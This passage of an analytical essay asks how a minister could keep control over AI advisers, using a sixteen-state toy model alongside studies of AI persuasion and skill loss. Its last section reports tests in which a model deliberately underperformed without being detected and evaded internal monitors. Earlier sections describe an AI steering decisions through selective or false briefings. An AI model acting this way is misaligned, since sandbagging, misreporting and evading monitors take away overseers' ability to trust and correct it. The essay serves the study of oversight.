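None of these writers derives control from possession of a model, so the derivation below is original. However, it uses only Ashby's law and a standard theorem of information theory.

Let society work like the dial with sixteen equally likely positions, numbered 0 to 15, where S is the state, R the action and Z the outcome:

Z = S + R mod 16

Suppose an AI system knows the state of society, S, and a minister doesn't. She chooses a target G, and the AI sets its action R = G − S mod 16. The outcome is S + R mod 16, which equals G. If society is in state 13 and she wants 5, the AI takes action 8, and 13 + 8 = 21, which is 5 after subtracting 16. She gets the outcome she chose in every state, although she has no information about society. Ashby's law still applies, because the action has to carry 4 bits about the state to remove 4 bits of uncertainty, but only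 the regulator, here the AI, needs that information.

Now suppose the minister insists on choosing R herself, and the AI gives her a one-bit briefing B, such as whether S is 8 or more. If she has no other source, her choice can depend on the state only through the briefing. The *data-processing inequality* then gives:

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; B) ≤ 1 bit

The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that B and R together carry about S in either order:

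I(S; B) + I(S; R | B) = I(S; R) + I(S; B | R)

Once B is known, R adds no information about S, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(S; R) can't exceed I(S; B). The minister can't get more information about society out of her briefing than the AI put in, however cleverly she thinks about it. At least 3 of the 4 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain, as with the lamp on the dial.

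It also matters which bit she gets. Suppose she would accept any outcome from 0 to 7, or alternatively any even outcome.

| The briefing reveals | Success if she wants 0 to 7 | Success if she wants an even outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half the time | Half the time |
| Whether S is 8 or more | Always | Half the time |
| Whether S is odd | Half the time | Always |

Each of the two briefings contains exactly 1 bit of information, but each is useless for one of her goals. The AI chooses which briefing she gets, and so decides which goal she can reach.

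A narrow briefing also limits the AI. Suppose the minister adds 8 when she hears that S is 8 or more, and otherwise does nothing. An AI that always lied would keep the outcome between 8 and 15, the opposite of what she wanted. But an AI aiming for outcome 3 could produce it only when S was 3 or 11. If she instead accepted a full report of the state and calculated R from it, an AI that knew her target could produce any outcome by choosing which false state to report.

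So a minister can have complete control by setting the target, but may have hardly any if she makes every decision herself from a summary. Kulveit and colleagues' suggested remedies include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions. If that meant an official approving each action based on a paragraph written by the AI, people could have less control than if they set targets. But setting targets works this well only because the example assumes so much.

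### Choosing a target without knowing what is possible

In the example, every target is reachable from every state. Suppose instead that the AI can move society by at most three steps. From state 2, it can reach only 2, 3, 4 or 5, so a minister who asks for 10 can't get it. To choose sensibly, she has to know which targets are reachable from the current state. If she has to ask the AI, and it offers her only 3 and 5, it has already made part of the choice for her by leaving out 2 and 4.

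She may also specify too little. If she asks only for an even outcome, she settles 1 bit and leaves the other 3 to the AI. Real targets usually leave part of the outcome open too, and the regulator chooses that part. A government that asks for low unemployment, for example, could get it through subsidized jobs, a shorter working week or a narrower definition of "unemployed".

Adding more numbers to the target helps only with consequences that somebody thought to measure. Davies's main example is the doctrine that managers should maximize shareholder value, which reduced everything a company might care about to its share price. Companies run this way did well in the calm years before 2007, but they had little capacity left to deal with a shock. He concludes that stable systems use part of their capacity to explore other possibilities instead of maximizing a fixed objective.

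Beer's plan for a viable organization casts further doubt on a minister who only sets targets. The plan has five functions: doing the work, preventing clashes, managing present operations, watching for changes in the outside world and deciding what the organization is for. If people kept only the last function and handed the others to AI, they would still have to balance present efficiency against preparing for the future, because Beer gives that job to whoever decides the organization's purpose. They would need to know something about both, and all of that knowledge would come from the AI.

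### Finding out whether the AI did as asked

The minister also needs the AI to pursue the target she gave it. Because she doesn't know the state, she can't learn anything about which target it is pursuing by watching its actions. Action 8 is right for target 5 if the state is 13, but it is also right for target 0 if the state is 8, and there is one such state for every possible target.

She would see it immediately from the outcome, if she could observe the outcome herself. She couldn't if the AI also compiled the statistics, because it could report 5 whatever had happened. Information can also arrive too late or in an unusable form. According to Curry's review, Davies found that there were plenty of warnings before the 2008 financial crisis, but "none in a form that could be recognised as requiring action".

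The people affected by a policy are an independent source of information, and they can notice that their benefits have stopped without a model of society. An accountability sink cuts off this source. One remedy is a channel that bypasses the usual levels of management, like the cord any Toyota worker could pull to stop the assembly line. A ministry could give citizens a similar channel, as long as an AI system didn't decide which complaints reached the minister.

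The evidence on whether advanced AI systems pursue the goals people give them is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra, released that September, stays within its authorized scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. However, OpenAI made this measurement itself, and code is much easier to check than an economic policy.

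Kulveit and colleagues add that obedience may not be enough, because each AI system could do what its user asked while the systems' combined effects moved society away from what people want. If sixteen ministries each had an obedient AI and a different target for the same outcome, at most one ministry could fully meet its target.

### When the AI influences the choice of target

If the AI persuades the minister to want 6 instead of 5 and then delivers 6, an overseer who checks only the outcome will see that it obeyed her but won't detect that the AI influenced what she wanted.

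Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI could be in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments covering 18,978 written conversations, AI systems and humans tried to persuade members of the British public. On policy questions, people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

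The effect extended to donations. In a test where people could give a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21p over a neutral conversation, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7p.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

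These results don't show that an AI adviser would take over a minister's goals. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, the participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and the effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 in people contacted again five to ten months later. But a minister who consulted the same system every day would keep renewing the effect. The experiments also suggest an easy precaution, limiting how much an AI adviser can write and how quickly.

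Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could shift power to the companies that supply it, even if everyone has equal access, because a supplier can decide which positions its model will argue for. The minister would then lose control of the target to other people rather than to a machine.

### Could the institution take over again?

A minister can threaten to replace the AI only if the government could manage without it. Beer compared some organizations to a cat that has lost the higher part of its brain. According to New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024), such a cat might still groom itself, but it "can't generate its own responses to change". A ministry that stopped doing its own analysis might likewise run smoothly until something unexpected happened.

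The most direct evidence that skills fade comes from medicine. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the tool with those done in the three months after, also without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648).

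That is a large drop, but nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods. Differences in the patients or the season might explain part of it, and the doctors may also have treated patients differently depending on whether they chose to use the AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The figures show the percentage of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

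| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up the AI. The inexperienced doctors appeared to improve, largely because the three who had found growths least often at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, so the trial provides no evidence that these doctors learned anything lasting from the AI. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a decline as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The AI hadn't helped those doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

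Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI use harms an experienced person's skills. Neither covers whether people who have always worked with AI ever learn to do without it, which would matter most to a ministry. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over. A ministry could then lose its forecasters because nobody had trained to replace them, even if no forecaster had got worse.

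A ministry might instead replace one AI system with another. The switch would require much less human skill, but the ministry would still have to judge whether the new system was better.

### Ministers have always relied on experts

A strong objection to treating any of this as new is that voters have never held the operative model of the economy, and few ministers have. Both rely on economists, engineers and epidemiologists whose models they couldn't reproduce. Yet voters who can't forecast inflation can still remove a government when prices rise too fast. They respond to the error, much like a thermostat, and this has given them real influence over policies they don't understand.

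In the 1970s, American officials relied on estimates of potential output that were badly wrong, and high inflation lasted for years. Voters could see that prices were rising, but they couldn't see that the estimates were at fault. The model could be corrected because other economists could use the published figures to work out what had happened.

According to Hachette UK's *The Unaccountability Machine*, Beer argued as early as the 1950s that organizations are artificial intelligences that can make decisions none of their members intend. On this view, ministers gave up much of their control long before language models existed.

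Still, human experts differ from AI systems in ways that matter to the minister. They disagree with each other in public, and they live in the society they advise on, so bad policies hurt them too. A human expert also can't talk to a million voters at once. Officials can refuse an order, a safeguard that Kulveit and colleagues emphasize and that would disappear if AI systems carried out policies as well as recommending them. The long record of government by expert advice is good evidence that people can steer using models they don't hold themselves, but throughout that record the experts were people and there were always other experts to ask.

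### What an overseer has to know

An overseer could try to understand society, the AI or only the results. In the sixteen-state example, she can discover which target a competent AI is pursuing by looking at the outcome, or by working out the outcome from the state and the action. She learns nothing about the target from the state alone or the action alone.

Checking an AI's results is a much easier way to oversee it, since it requires only a target and a reliable measure. It is enough when results come quickly and mistakes are easy to reverse. An AI that set bus timetables could be left to experiment, because passengers would complain within a day and the operator could restore the old timetable the next morning. But a pension reform may take thirty years to show its effects, and by then the people it has harmed will have retired.

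For slow or irreversible decisions, the overseer has to judge the action before its results arrive. One way is to predict the outcome herself, which requires a model of society. Her model needn't be as detailed as the AI's, because she only has to evaluate the action it proposes, not search through the alternatives.

The other way is to predict the AI. She would need to know which kinds of questions it gets wrong, what it does when instructions conflict, and whether it behaves differently when nobody is checking. She wouldn't need a copy of its model of society, just as a patient can choose a surgeon without knowing how to operate.

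A good track record is weaker evidence than it looks. An AI with a 3 per cent chance of making a disastrous mistake in each decision would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making 100 decisions without one. So 100 successes can't confidently rule out a 3 per cent error rate, which is far too high for decisions that could cause a famine or a war. Successes in ordinary years also reveal little about how the system would behave in a crisis. And if it behaved well only because it expected someone to check the results, its record wouldn't show how it would make decisions that nobody could check.

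### A rough model, rival models or reading the AI's model

A ministry that wants more than results could keep a rough model of its own. Suppose its analysts can always tell which quarter of the range the state is in (0 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11 or 12 to 15), but not the exact state. The minister calculates her action from the state the AI reports, so a dishonest AI could bring about any outcome if there were no analysts to check it. Because they would notice a report from the wrong quarter, a false report that escapes notice can make the outcome miss her target by at most three steps. If she had to switch the AI off, the analysts could still keep the outcome within a range of four values instead of sixteen.

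Two bits of independent knowledge therefore provide a check and a fallback. To stay independent, the analysts have to make their estimate before they see the AI's, and from data that the AI didn't prepare. Kulveit and colleagues expect safeguards of this sort to be stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Analysts cost money, and a government under pressure to save it could easily conclude that analysts who are less accurate than the AI serve no purpose.

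Consulting rival AI systems would cost less, but its value depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose two systems each misidentify the state one year in ten. If their errors are independent and every wrong state is equally likely, they will agree on the same wrong state only once in 1,500 years. If both learned from the same misleading statistics, they could make the same mistake one year in ten, and the minister would get no warning. Tests of interest-rate rules in four different models had the same limitation, because those models shared several assumptions. Even when the systems disagree, the minister learns only that at least one is wrong, and she needs some knowledge of her own to decide which to believe.

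The third option is to read the AI's own model. Only this would give the minister the AI's knowledge of what untried policies would do, so that she could compare targets before choosing one. Developers can infer a model from the AI's choices, as Richens and colleagues proposed, or read its *chain of thought*, the text that many systems produce while they work through a problem.

A model's chain of thought is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien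 intelligence"* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and they don't show that it hides its reasoning in normal use. The company also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Working out how a pension reform would affect a country presumably takes a lot of reasoning, so the model's chain of thought might still be informative. But OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

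The problem could also get worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

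Even a perfectly readable model of a country would be far too large for a minister to read. She would have to rely on a summary, and if the AI wrote it, the AI would choose what to include. She would do better to ask her own questions. In the sixteen-state society, if she wants an outcome from 0 to 7, she can ask whether the state is 8 or more and ignore whether it is odd. That one answer is enough if it is true, whereas identifying the exact state would take four. She would therefore also need analysts who could check some of the answers.
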